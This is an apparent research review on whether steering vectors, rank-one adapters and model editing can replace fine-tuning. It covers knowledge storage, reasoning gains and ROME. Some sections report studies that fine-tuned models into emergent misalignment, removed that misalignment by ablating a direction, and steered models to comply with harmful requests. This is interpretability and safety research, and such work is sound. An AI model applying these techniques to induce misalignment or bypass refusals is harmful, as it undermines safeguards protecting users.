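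Both conditions used the same directions, so a missing second direction did not cause the failure. The failure also doesn't show that every constant shift would fail, because all blocks shared one strength and the researchers did not train a constant vector for the task. A trained vector might have used a condition that later layers already compute, as in the trigger experiment.

Gates helped much more on some ordinary tasks than on others. Averaged over the four models, replacing the fixed strength with a gate raised accuracy from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics and from 43% to 65% on translation, but only from 86% to 87.5% on positive sentiment. Gates made even random directions useful. On Qwen2.5-7B, gated random directions averaged 72.4% over eleven tasks, compared with 65.1% for the probe's directions at a fixed strength. On three Llama models, however, they did worse. So when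 every block has a trained gate, good performance is weak evidence that the write directions mean anything.

### Nine rank-one adapters

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice using nine rank-one adapters, each on the MLP down-projection of a different layer. Different adapters seem to have different roles. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.25% of the time.

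Each of the nine adapters has a single gate, a number that describes how strongly the adapter acts at a given token. In an Alignment Forum post, Anna Soligo and Ed Turner report using these numbers to look for specialisation. They sorted the model's answers into four groups, by whether they were medical and whether they were aligned or misaligned, and trained logistic regressions to distinguish each pair of groups using only the gates. Accuracy was over 60% for every pair, but the best result was only 69%, for aligned and misaligned medical answers.

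The pattern was clearer when Soligo and Turner kept only the tokens that mattered most to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions. The classifier then relied on two adapters to separate medical from non-medical misaligned answers, and on six to separate misaligned from aligned answers on other subjects. They also steered the model with subsets of the adapters and report that the results supported this division.

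These results show that training used separate directions for the topic and for general misalignment, but they do not show that either behaviour needs more than one direction. Other experiments produced general misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, and narrow misalignment with a single steering vector trained under a penalty. The two medical adapters also did not keep the nine-adapter model's misbehaviour narrow.

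The six general adapters also seem to work largely through one shared direction. Misalignment fell from 11.25% to 1% when the researchers removed a single direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing a direction taken from this model also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a second model, which had 336 rank-32 adapters and was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Most of the second model's broad misalignment depended on one direction, even though it had 10,752 read-write pairs.

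Two directions with a low cosine can still have overlapping effects. The single rank-one adapter described earlier had a write direction almost perpendicular to the difference between average activations. When the researchers steered with each of these two vectors separately, the changes in later layers had a cosine of 0.42, significantly higher than for random vectors. Counting directions at the edited layer can therefore overstate how many different effects the change has.

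### Vectors extracted from adapters

Other researchers have tried to replace a single-layer adapter with a constant vector and recovered only part of its effect. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code, with LoRA on one layer at a time. Adapters on layers 21 and 41 caused the most broad misalignment, while one on layer 51 caused almost none. To extract a vector from a rank-32 adapter, they recorded how the adapter changed its layer's output at each token of an unrelated task, then averaged the changes that were most similar to one another.

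Adding this vector to the original model produced similar misaligned answers, but only after the researchers multiplied it by 20 to 150, depending on the layer. At the same level of misalignment, the steered model was less coherent than the one with the adapter. The researchers concluded that a single vector at one layer probably can't capture emergent misalignment.

The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this *averaged* vector was a poor substitute for the adapter. A trained vector might have done much better, as in the image-generation experiments. The same caution applies to *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a post about 48 rank-2 adapters, one per layer, trained to make a model answer in unusual ways. Averaging reduced about a quarter of the adapters to interpretable vectors. Some of the others caused interpretable behaviour that their averaged vectors did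 not reproduce, but trained vectors might have.

### Raising the rank

If many behaviours needed several directions per layer, raising the rank would often help. Hsu and colleagues compared ranks 1, 4 and 8 on ten tasks, using LoRA and ReFT, a similar method that applies a low-rank adapter to activations instead of weights. The table averages their results over four models. Its last two rows show how steering towards refusing harmful requests changed average accuracy over eleven tasks, including refusal.

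| Measure | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, accuracy on the trained task | 75.5% | 77.5% | 75.5% |
| ReFT, accuracy on the trained task | 75.1% | 68.9% | 68.6% |
| LoRA trained to refuse, change over all tasks (points) | −19.6 | −14.1 | −15.0 |
| ReFT trained to refuse, change over all tasks (points) | −27.3 | −13.8 | −12.9 |

Higher ranks did not consistently improve accuracy on the trained task. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.4 points at rank 4 and lost nearly all of them at rank 8, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.5 points at rank 4 and regained them at rank 8. A rank-8 adapter can do anything a rank-1 adapter can, by setting its other seven components to zero, so the worse ReFT results must come from training. With only ten training examples per task, the extra directions may mostly have caused overfitting.

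Every block had its own adapter, so even the rank-1 version had dozens of write directions in the larger models. The result therefore doesn't mean that one direction was enough for these tasks.

The off-target results look different. Adapters trained to refuse did less damage overall at higher ranks, and with ReFT the average loss fell by half. This resembles the insecure-code experiments, in which rank had a clearer effect on broad misalignment than on writing insecure code. However, Hsu and colleagues used a lower learning rate at ranks 4 and 8, which might also explain the difference. They also found no clear trend when steering towards step-by-step mathematics.

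### Combining behaviours

Wanting several behaviours at once is an obvious reason to use several directions. *First-Order Steering*, from October 2026, starts with a separate LoRA adapter for each behaviour. A developer can add the adapters' weight changes with adjustable strengths s₁, …, sₙ:

W(s) = W + s₁ΔW₁ + … + sₙΔWₙ.

Let h(x, s) be a layer's output on input x. For small strengths, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

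h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + Σₖ sₖ ∂h/∂sₖ(x, 0) + r(x, s),

where r is the remainder. Each derivative is a vector that describes how the output starts to move as the developer turns up behaviour k. This vector still depends on x, so the method averages it over many prompts to get a constant vₖ. To combine behaviours, it adds up the vectors sₖvₖ.

The method has two sources of error, which a one-dimensional example can separate. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. The first behaviour adds s₁ to the 2, and the second adds s₂ to the 3. The output is

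(2 + s₁)(3 + s₂)x = (6 + 3s₁ + 2s₂ + s₁s₂)x.

The first-order expansion drops the term s₁s₂x, which is zero unless both behaviours are on. If the inputs are 1 and 3, averaging gives v₁ = 6 and v₂ = 4.

| Behaviours on (strength 1) | Input x | True shift | First-order shift | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First only | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
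| Both | 3 | 18 | 15 | 10 |

By Taylor's theorem, the remainder is at most a constant times |s|², where the constant depends on the second derivatives of h with respect to the strengths. Doubling every strength can therefore roughly quadruple the remainder.

The averaging error is the variance of the shift across inputs. To see why, let δ(x) be the shift that the constant should replace and δ̄ its average. For any constant v,

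mean |δ(x) − v|² = mean |δ(x) − δ̄|² + |δ̄ − v|².

The first term on the right is the variance, which does not depend on v. The second is zero when v = δ̄. So δ̄ is the best constant at that layer, and the variance is the error that remains. For the first behaviour in the example, the shifts are 3 and 9, the best constant is 6, and the remaining mean squared error is 9.

*First-Order Steering* bounds this error by L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivatives change with the input. To reduce both errors, the paper introduces HeRD-Merging, which trains an extra low-rank matrix for each combination of behaviours. The extra matrix for behaviours 1 and 2 is multiplied by the product of their strengths, s₁s₂, so a first-order expansion in the strengths would drop it. The paper therefore expands in the weight change instead, which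 gives each combination its own steering vector. Three behaviours then have seven vectors, with one for each behaviour, one for each pair and one for all three together.

The researchers tested the method on three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. A classifier checked whether each output had the requested styles. The table shows average scores for HeRD-Merging.

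| Model | Merged weights, all layers | Constant vectors, all layers | Constant vector, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 35.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% |

At one layer, these vectors averaged 46.4% over the three models, compared with 42.6% without the extra matrices and 30.3% for the best competing steering method. But replacing the merged weights with constants worked less well, and how much less depended on the style. On Mistral, constants at all layers produced bullet points 64.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the merged weights, and analogies 0.3% of the time, compared with 76.0%. Constants may have done so badly on analogies because a suitable analogy depends on the prompt, though a trained constant might have done better.

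The scores don't show how much harder it is to combine behaviours, because they pool requests for one, two and three styles. They also count only outputs for which the developer had requested the style, so they don't measure how often a style appeared without being requested.

### A test procedure

A developer who wants to know how simple a change could replace a model's fine-tuning can start with the singular values of the weight change, because computing them requires no new training. The stable rank summarizes these values in one number, the sum of their squares divided by the square of the largest. It is 1 for a rank-one change and k for a change with k equal singular values. The developer can also keep only the largest components, add them to the base model and measure the recovery share.

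Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the top component of each matrix preserved about 99% of the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning. Models trained on worked examples needed more components. However, the paper's measure divides the simplified model's accuracy by the fully trained model's. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the base model scores 75% on that measure, although its recovery share is zero.

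In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from training the leading directions recover. They kept the top 1% of components of the weight change in each matrix, which is 16 directions for a matrix 1,536 numbers wide, and scaled them up to the size of the original change. For a model trained on a teacher's feedback on its own answers, this recovered 120% of the gain on AIME 2024. For a model trained on fixed examples, accuracy fell from 38.3% to 1.7%, below the base model's 29.2%. But the leading directions held a smaller share of the second model's weight change, so they were scaled up by a factor of about 2.6, compared with 1.9 for the first. Some of the drop may therefore come from the larger scaling rather than the missing directions.

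If a truncated weight change works, the discarded components were unnecessary, but if it fails, a different low-rank change might still work. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for an image model, whose full fine-tuning updates were compressible but lost performance when truncated. Singular values also don't reflect which inputs occur. For example, if a weight change is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, the first component has 90% of its squared size. But on an input of (0.1, 1), the output moves by (0.3, 1), and the first component accounts for only 8% of the squared movement.

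The next test is therefore **the spread of the output shifts over real inputs**. The developer feeds the same inputs to the original and changed layers, records the shifts, and calculates how much of their average squared length a constant could reproduce and how much a single direction with a freely chosen gate could. The developer needs both numbers because shifts that a constant fits equally well can differ in whether they need more than one direction. For example, shifts of (1, 0) and (3, 0) have the same variance as shifts of (2, 1) and (2, −1), and in both cases the best constant, (2, 0), reproduces 80% of the squared length. A gate along one direction reproduces all of the first pair but only 80% of the second.

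The spread also depends on where the developer measures it, because even a rank-one change to a query or key matrix can affect many directions by the end of the block. A wide spread at any point describes how this particular fine-tuned model behaves, and a simpler change might produce the same behaviour in a different way.

So the developer should next train a constant vector on the model's final outputs, from several starting points and at several layers, because a trained vector may succeed where an averaged one fails. If a trained vector works, as it largely did for Sinii and colleagues on mathematics, the behaviour needs no gate at those sites, because later layers supply any condition it depends on. If well-tuned trained vectors repeatedly fail, that is better evidence than the failure of an averaged vector that the behaviour needs more than a constant, though still not proof.

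If the constant fails, the developer can try a rank-one update of the same size, at the same site and on the same data. The update has more trainable numbers than a constant shift, so a fair comparison should match the totals, for instance by giving the constants more sites. If the update works where a matched constant failed, the improvement probably comes from the gate, and the behaviour doesn't need a second write direction at that site.

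If the rank-one update also fails, a rank-one solution may still exist that training didn't find. When Hsu and colleagues tried to make models comply with harmful requests, rank-one LoRA and ReFT succeeded at most 2% of the time. Directions taken from a probe succeeded 39–76% of the time at a fixed strength and 65–88% with a trained gate. A rank-one ReFT adapter has nearly the same form as a gated direction, so it could probably have expressed a much better solution than the one training found.

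The developer can then try higher ranks, tuning the learning rate separately for each. If rank 4 works after several failures at rank 1, the extra directions helped, but they may have made training easier rather than expressed something rank 1 cannot. The developer can test this by truncating the rank-4 solution to rank 1 and continuing training from there. If that recovers the behaviour, one direction is enough. If every rank fails equally, the obstacle is probably something other than rank, such as the training data or a condition like exclusive-or, which no linear change can create at the layer. Proving that one direction cannot work requires a calculation, and the proof applies only to the displacements and layer specified in it.

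At every step, the developer should score target and off-target inputs separately, and check individual results as well as averages. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering vectors moved models in the intended direction on average, but had the opposite effect on 29–43% of test examples. On individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. The off-target set should include near misses, such as questions in the same format about other subjects, because an unwanted change is most likely to spread to them.

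A high score on target inputs doesn't show whether the behaviour also appears on other inputs. When Hsu and colleagues trained a rank-one LoRA to make Llama-3.1-70B refuse harmful requests, its accuracy on the refusal task rose by 46 points, but its accuracy on writing with positive sentiment fell by 95 points.

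## Can one direction teach a model something it does not know?

A single direction can make a model much better at mathematics, or make it treat an invented name as the name of a city it already knows. In both cases the frozen weights supply nearly all the knowledge. Storing new associations, such as the phone numbers of fictional people, is harder because the frozen weights contain nothing that links each name to its number. A constant shift cannot store a table of such facts at the layer where it acts.

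### Why a constant shift has no address

To use a table of facts, a model needs a way to find the right entry as well as the entries themselves. To look up Ann's phone number, for example, it has to use the name "Ann" to select her entry rather than Bob's. A constant shift adds the same vector whichever name the question contains, so it cannot select an entry.

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model whether each of several fictional people lives in Oslo or Lima by adding a constant shift just before the final matrix. For each name, the untrained model gives "Oslo" some small, accidental lead over "Lima", and the shift changes every lead by the same amount.

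| Person | Lead for "Oslo" before | After a shift of −0.2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.3 | 0.1 | Oslo |
| Bob | 0.1 | −0.1 | Lima |
| Cal | −0.2 | −0.4 | Lima |

No shift can put Bob in Oslo and Ann in Lima, because Oslo's lead over Lima is always 0.2 larger for Ann than for Bob. The shift only sets a cut-off in a ranking that already exists. With ten people, it can produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible ways to assign them to the two cities.

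The gate in a rank-one update lets it respond to Ann and not to Bob, but whenever it responds, it adds a multiple of the same vector b. If ten facts need ten linearly independent displacements at one layer, the weight change needs rank ten, by the calculation for rearranged features. Later layers could in principle decode the distance moved along b, with 1 for Oslo and 2 for Lima, but only if the frozen weights happen to work that way.

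A single vector is large enough to hold the information a model lacks. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) compressed texts into trained input vectors, and a frozen language model could reproduce the texts from those vectors. One vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens, and sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B. However, reciting a text is easier than looking up a fact, because the words already produced show the model where it is in the text. These vectors also occupy their own input positions, which the model can attend to at every later step.

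Input vectors did much worse when they had to hold many separate sequences. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained input vectors and LoRA adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a set of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. A model cannot guess random tokens, so if it can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored the difference. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, 190 trained input vectors stored 0.19 bits per trained number, or about ten sequences' worth in total. LoRA adapters of about the same size stored 2.0 to 3.1 bits per number.

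Training may partly explain this gap. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that some transformers can memorise n sequences of length N using a prompt whose length grows roughly as √(nN). Like the earlier universality theorems, the proof shows that a solution exists but not that training will find it.

### Drawing out mathematical reasoning

Constant vectors do well on mathematics, which requires no such table. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and received a reward for each one with the correct answer in a marked box. They compared the vectors with rank-4 LoRA and with reinforcement learning on all the weights. The results table shows the accuracy of models trained and tested on the same dataset, either GSM8K or the harder MATH.

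| Model | Dataset | Untrained | Vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
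| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

Sinii and colleagues also trained on each dataset and tested on the other, for sixteen comparisons in all. The vectors matched or beat full training in six. In nine of the other ten, LoRA came closer to full training than the vectors. LoRA closed the remaining gap completely in only two cases, although the paper describes it as always bridging the gap. LoRA also had more than one direction per matrix, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the gates or from the extra directions.

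The near-zero scores of the untrained models probably exaggerate how much they learned from the vectors. A solution counts only if its answer is in the box, and a model without instruction training may often leave the box out. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B but has had instruction training, already scored 66% on GSM8K.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills that the model already has. They base this on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains, not create new ones. The accuracy figures don't test that assumption. The meaning of "already contains" is also unclear. In the exclusive-or example, the frozen weights contained the units that the condition needed, but without the shift the output was zero on every prompt, so the original model's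 behaviour would not have revealed the ability.

The vectors themselves give some independent support. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the words closest to the vector at layer 17 included "correctness" and "precision", and those closest to the vector at layer 30 included "because", "therefore" and "however". This looks more like encouragement to reason step by step than like new mathematical knowledge. (The vector at layer 2 lay closest to programming terms and proper names, which is harder to interpret.)

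### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes changing a model by training very few numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on GSM8K before this training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

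The measured gain depends heavily on the starting score. The same paper also lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, from an earlier study. From that baseline, training 13 parameters adds about 4 points instead of 15. The result holds up better on harder problems. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, and 55.2% after training all of them. Training 13 parameters therefore recovered about 66% of the gain from full training, and training 196 recovered 87%.

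Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between the two training methods to how much information the model has to absorb under each. If a worked solution is 100 tokens long and the model needs an average of one bit to encode each token, supervised training pushes the model to absorb 100 bits, most of which concern wording. The data doesn't mark which of those bits matter for getting the answer right.

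In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, so new information about the task comes only from the rewards. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so four solutions to a problem provide at most four bits. Over many samples, the features of a solution that lead to correct answers correlate with the reward and their effects accumulate, while the effects of irrelevant differences in wording tend to cancel.

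This hypothesis would explain why reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters than supervised training, but not why 13 are enough. Morris and colleagues used four solutions per problem, 7,500 problems and three passes through the data, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, while 13 parameters at 16 bits each hold 208. They suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training only has to change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer.

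Thirteen parameters are also not thirteen directions. The method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix W by

UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V contain the two strongest singular directions of W and their singular values, the P's are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, and only the v's are trainable. Many matrices share the same v's, so one trained number can alter the whole network. If the method changes seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, it can write in up to 392 directions. A steering vector at a single layer of the same model has 3,584 trained numbers but writes in only one direction. The experiment therefore shows how few numbers training has to set, but it provides little evidence about how few directions the change needs.

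### Secrets that a reward cannot teach

The information argument implies that reinforcement learning should struggle to store a new fact, because a model rarely guesses the fact and so rarely receives a reward. Tan and colleagues tested this by training the same rank-4 LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with both methods. Most of the training questions asked for a detail from a personnel record in the prompt. They also planted secrets, such as a two-digit code for a fictional user, that appeared only as training targets.

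Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in the eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none of either. For a two-digit code planted 64 times, the model sampled 1,536 answers during reinforcement learning, and at most 10 were correct. It never produced any of the eight-digit numbers. Both methods used the same adapter, so the adapter could express the facts, but reinforcement learning did not find them.

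Reinforcement learning stores answers that the model often produces. On three-digit addition, supervised training and reinforcement learning both raised accuracy from 77% to about 95%. The supervised adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement-learning adapter stored about 57, compared with control adapters trained on other sums.

### A new name for a known city

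Teaching a model that "City 12345" is Tokyo is easier than teaching it a secret such as a phone number, because its weights already contain many facts about Tokyo. The model only has to learn which city the name refers to, and picking one of a thousand known cities takes about 10 bits. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, and learning one doesn't help with learning another.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on examples that gave the distance and direction between "City 12345" and other cities but never included its real name. They then tested whether the model could name the city and answer other questions about it. In the function task described earlier, the codename was six random letters and the hidden function was, for example, 3x + 2.

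For both tasks, the researchers trained a constant vector and added it only at the codename's tokens. At the best layer for each task, the vectors did at least as well as LoRA adapters. The city result was more fragile, as the vectors for Tokyo worked to some extent at layers 14 to 16, while those for the function 3x + 2 worked across a range of early layers.

Subtracting the activation at the codename from the activation at the word "Tokyo" gives a vector that should work. If the activations are (1, 0, 2) at the codename and (4, 1, 2) at "Tokyo", the difference is (3, 1, 0). Adding it at the codename gives later layers exactly the activation they would receive from "Tokyo". Wang and colleagues computed such differences from averages over many uses of the real name, and in early layers these vectors also did well on the test.

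The trained vectors, however, had very low cosine similarity with the computed differences, and training runs from different random starting points produced vectors that were not very similar to each other. Many different vectors can therefore lead the model to the same concept. This fits the explanation Wang and colleagues also give for the risk task, that training only steers the model towards a concept it already has.

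The experimenters chose by hand which token positions to add the vector to, and a constant shift has no such condition. If a vector that means "Tokyo" were added at every token, it would push every word in the text towards Tokyo. A second codename, this one for Cairo, would need a second vector and another instruction about where to add it. The table of names stays in the experimenters' code, and each vector holds the content of one entry.

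LoRA adapters act at every token, so they had to learn any such condition. The vectors they added on these tasks lay close to one line even in unrelated text. The cosines that show this do not measure how far the adapters moved activations there, so it is unclear how well their gates distinguished the codename from other text.

### A new face

The best direct comparison of constant vectors and LoRA on new content comes from image generation. Meral and colleagues invented six people. For each, one image model drew a portrait from a written description, and another redrew the person in nine new scenes. They fine-tuned a LoRA adapter for FLUX.1-dev on each person's ten images, using an invented word as the person's name. They then fitted constant vectors to imitate each fine-tuned model, as in their reinforcement-learning experiments, and for comparison fitted a LoRA adapter with as many parameters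 as the vectors.

A face-recognition model measured how closely new images resembled the person. The table gives each method's recovery share, relative to the original fine-tuned adapter.

| Fictional person | LoRA of equal size | Constant vectors | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 68% | 14 |
| Second | 85% | 71% | 14 |
| Third | 81% | 73% | 8 |
| Fourth | 89% | 79% | 10 |
| Fifth | 91% | 83% | 8 |
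| Sixth | 85% | 71% | 14 |

The constant vectors could reproduce a person's general appearance but make the face look like someone else's. For four other subjects, including a toy cat and a cactus character, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% of the gain in similarity, while LoRA recovered 94% to 100%. The vectors tended to miss details such as the cat's painted face and the cactus's thorns.

LoRA did better for every person, by 8 to 14 points. The two methods had the same number of parameters and the same training data, so this is good evidence that input-dependent gates help with a new subject. LoRA showed no such advantage for the reinforcement-learning gains on the image models. But the experiment probably understates what constant vectors can do, because they were trained to imitate another model. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, vectors trained directly on the reward did better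 than vectors trained to imitate.

The experiment also doesn't test whether constant vectors can store a table of people, since each person had a separate set. A new face is only partly new content, because the model can already draw many kinds of eyes, noses and hair. A recovery share of about 74% is plausible if the vectors mostly select a combination of these features.

### How many facts LoRA can hold

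Rank-one LoRA can store thousands of facts if it covers many matrices. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-one adapters on the three MLP matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions from the DBpedia database that the model had never answered correctly. The model learned 500 of these facts with 100% accuracy and 3,000 with 98%. Across 32 layers, the adapter had 96 read-write pairs, or about one for every 31 facts in the larger set, so the model must combine pairs to store that many facts.

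Learning so many facts damaged other knowledge. With only ten new facts and no extra training data, the model's losses on other questions were more than ten times its gains (0.245 against 0.021 on the researchers' measure). When a few answers were common in the training data, the model also tended to give those answers to other questions. A constant shift towards the common answers, produced by part of the update, would explain this, but Pletenev and colleagues did not test that explanation.

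Phone numbers are much harder to store. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a list of fictional names and numbers, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. They also tried a modified training method that concentrates on tokens the model has not yet learned. The table includes one version of this method.

| LoRA rank | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | Llama-3.1-8B, modified training | Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | Qwen3-8B, modified training |
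|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 15.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 34.0% | 37.5% | 37.8% |
| 8 | 28.0% | 45.7% | 55.5% | 58.8% |
| 16 | 37.8% | 70.7% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| 32 | 47.0% | 96.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 59.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Recall rises steeply with rank, but the results for Llama show that it also depends on the training method. At rank 32, the modified method doubled recall without adding parameters, so ordinary training had left much of the adapter's capacity unused. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the model's first choice. If the model always picks its first choice, raising that probability further doesn't improve recall, so the method can concentrate training on the other tokens. This matters because one wrong digit makes the entire number wrong. If each digit of a ten-digit number were independently correct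 95% of the time, only about 60% of the numbers would be right.

Several differences between the studies may explain why rank one held 3,000 facts in one and almost no phone numbers in the other. The answers in DBpedia are often people, places and things that the model already knows, so an adapter only has to link a question to an existing concept, much as in the city task. Pletenev and colleagues also accepted any response that contained the answer or an alias of it. The training methods differed too, so there is no single number of facts that a given rank can hold.

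How much an adapter can store also depends on which matrices it changes. *User as Engram* (2026) tested LoRA on only the query, key and value matrices. With 100 facts, every rank from 8 up reached the highest recall possible in that test, but with 1,000 facts even rank 64 reached only 38%. In the random-token experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters on MLP matrices stored 2.27 bits per parameter, compared with 0.53 for adapters of about the same size on attention matrices.

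Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, varied the rank from 2 to 1,024 and also varied the number of facts. At each rank, performance was good up to some number of facts and then fell sharply. Higher ranks could hold more facts, but the number stored per parameter peaked at a low rank, around 4. Tan and colleagues found the opposite trend over the ranks they tested, with storage rising from 2.39 bits per parameter at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. The difference may come from training time. Back and colleagues stopped after 1,500 steps, which may be too few to fill a large adapter, while Tan and colleagues continued for 256,000.

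On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rank-one adapter covering every linear layer stored about 2.0 bits in each of its 1.15 million parameters, or 2.3 million bits in total. That would be enough for about 69,000 ten-digit numbers if the adapter needed no capacity to tell the names apart. But none of these experiments used just one rank-one update in the whole model, so they show how much multiple directions can store together.

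Storing facts separately doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. *Position* (2025) analyses a transformer with one layer and one attention head, in which a low-rank update can change an individual fact. Suppose one adapter stores that Ann works at Acme and another stores that Acme is in Oslo. According to the analysis, adding the two adapters does not let the model infer that Ann works in Oslo. This result may not apply to deeper models, which have more layers in which to do the second lookup.

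Several small adapters can together store more than one large adapter if something else selects the right one for each question. Back and colleagues split a phone book of 64,000 tokens among eight rank-4 adapters and compared them with one rank-32 adapter, which has the same total number of parameters. The single adapter ran out of capacity, while the eight small ones stayed accurate, but only because the researchers always switched on the adapter that contained the right name. They also tested questions about research papers, with each paper stored in its own adapter. When they selected adapters by searching for the most similar text instead of always using the right one, performance fell substantially, sometimes below that of a single adapter trained on all the papers.

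## How does rank-one factual editing confine a change to one subject?

Rank-one factual editing adds a single vector to a layer's output, scaled by a gate that is large when the model processes one subject's name and small otherwise. In the city experiment, the researchers chose by hand where to add the vector for Tokyo, and in the phone-book experiment they chose which adapter to switch on. In Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues used to change a model's location for the Space Needle to Paris, the read direction replaces this choice, so the edited weights themselves contain the condition.

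### A matrix as a memory

ROME relies on an idea that Kohonen and Anderson each described in 1972. A linear associative memory is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors, called keys and values, and gives back a value when multiplied by its key. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, start with the simplest case, in which every key has length one and is at right angles to the others. The matrix

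W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

then gives v₁ for k₁, because the dot product of k₁ with every other key is zero. Each term is a rank-one matrix with the value as its write direction and the key as its read direction. *Little by Little* (2025) interprets LoRA in the same way, with each rank-one piece of an adapter as a stored pair.

An N-dimensional space can contain at most N perpendicular keys, and when keys are not perpendicular, the simple sum mixes their values. If k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the sum gives v₁ + 0.6v₂ for k₁ instead of v₁. Using (1, −0.75) as the read direction for k₁ and (0, 1.25) for k₂ fixes this, because each has a dot product of 1 with its own key and 0 with the other. The best read direction for a key therefore depends on the other keys and may differ from the key itself.

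With more keys than dimensions, an exact solution may not exist. Kohonen's approach was to choose the W with the smallest total squared error. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values, this W satisfies

W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ.

Bau and colleagues treated a layer of an image generator as a memory of this kind and overwrote one of its entries. After one such edit, a generator of church pictures drew treetops in place of tower tops in every new picture. Meng and colleagues applied the same idea to the down-projection of an MLP in a language model.

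### Choosing a layer

Meng and colleagues decided where to edit by using causal tracing, which tests how much a single activation contributes to recalling a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they saved all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which made the correct answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, then measured how much of the lost probability came back.

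Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At the same token, restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs in the same way recovered only up to 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and they chose to edit layer 18 of 48.

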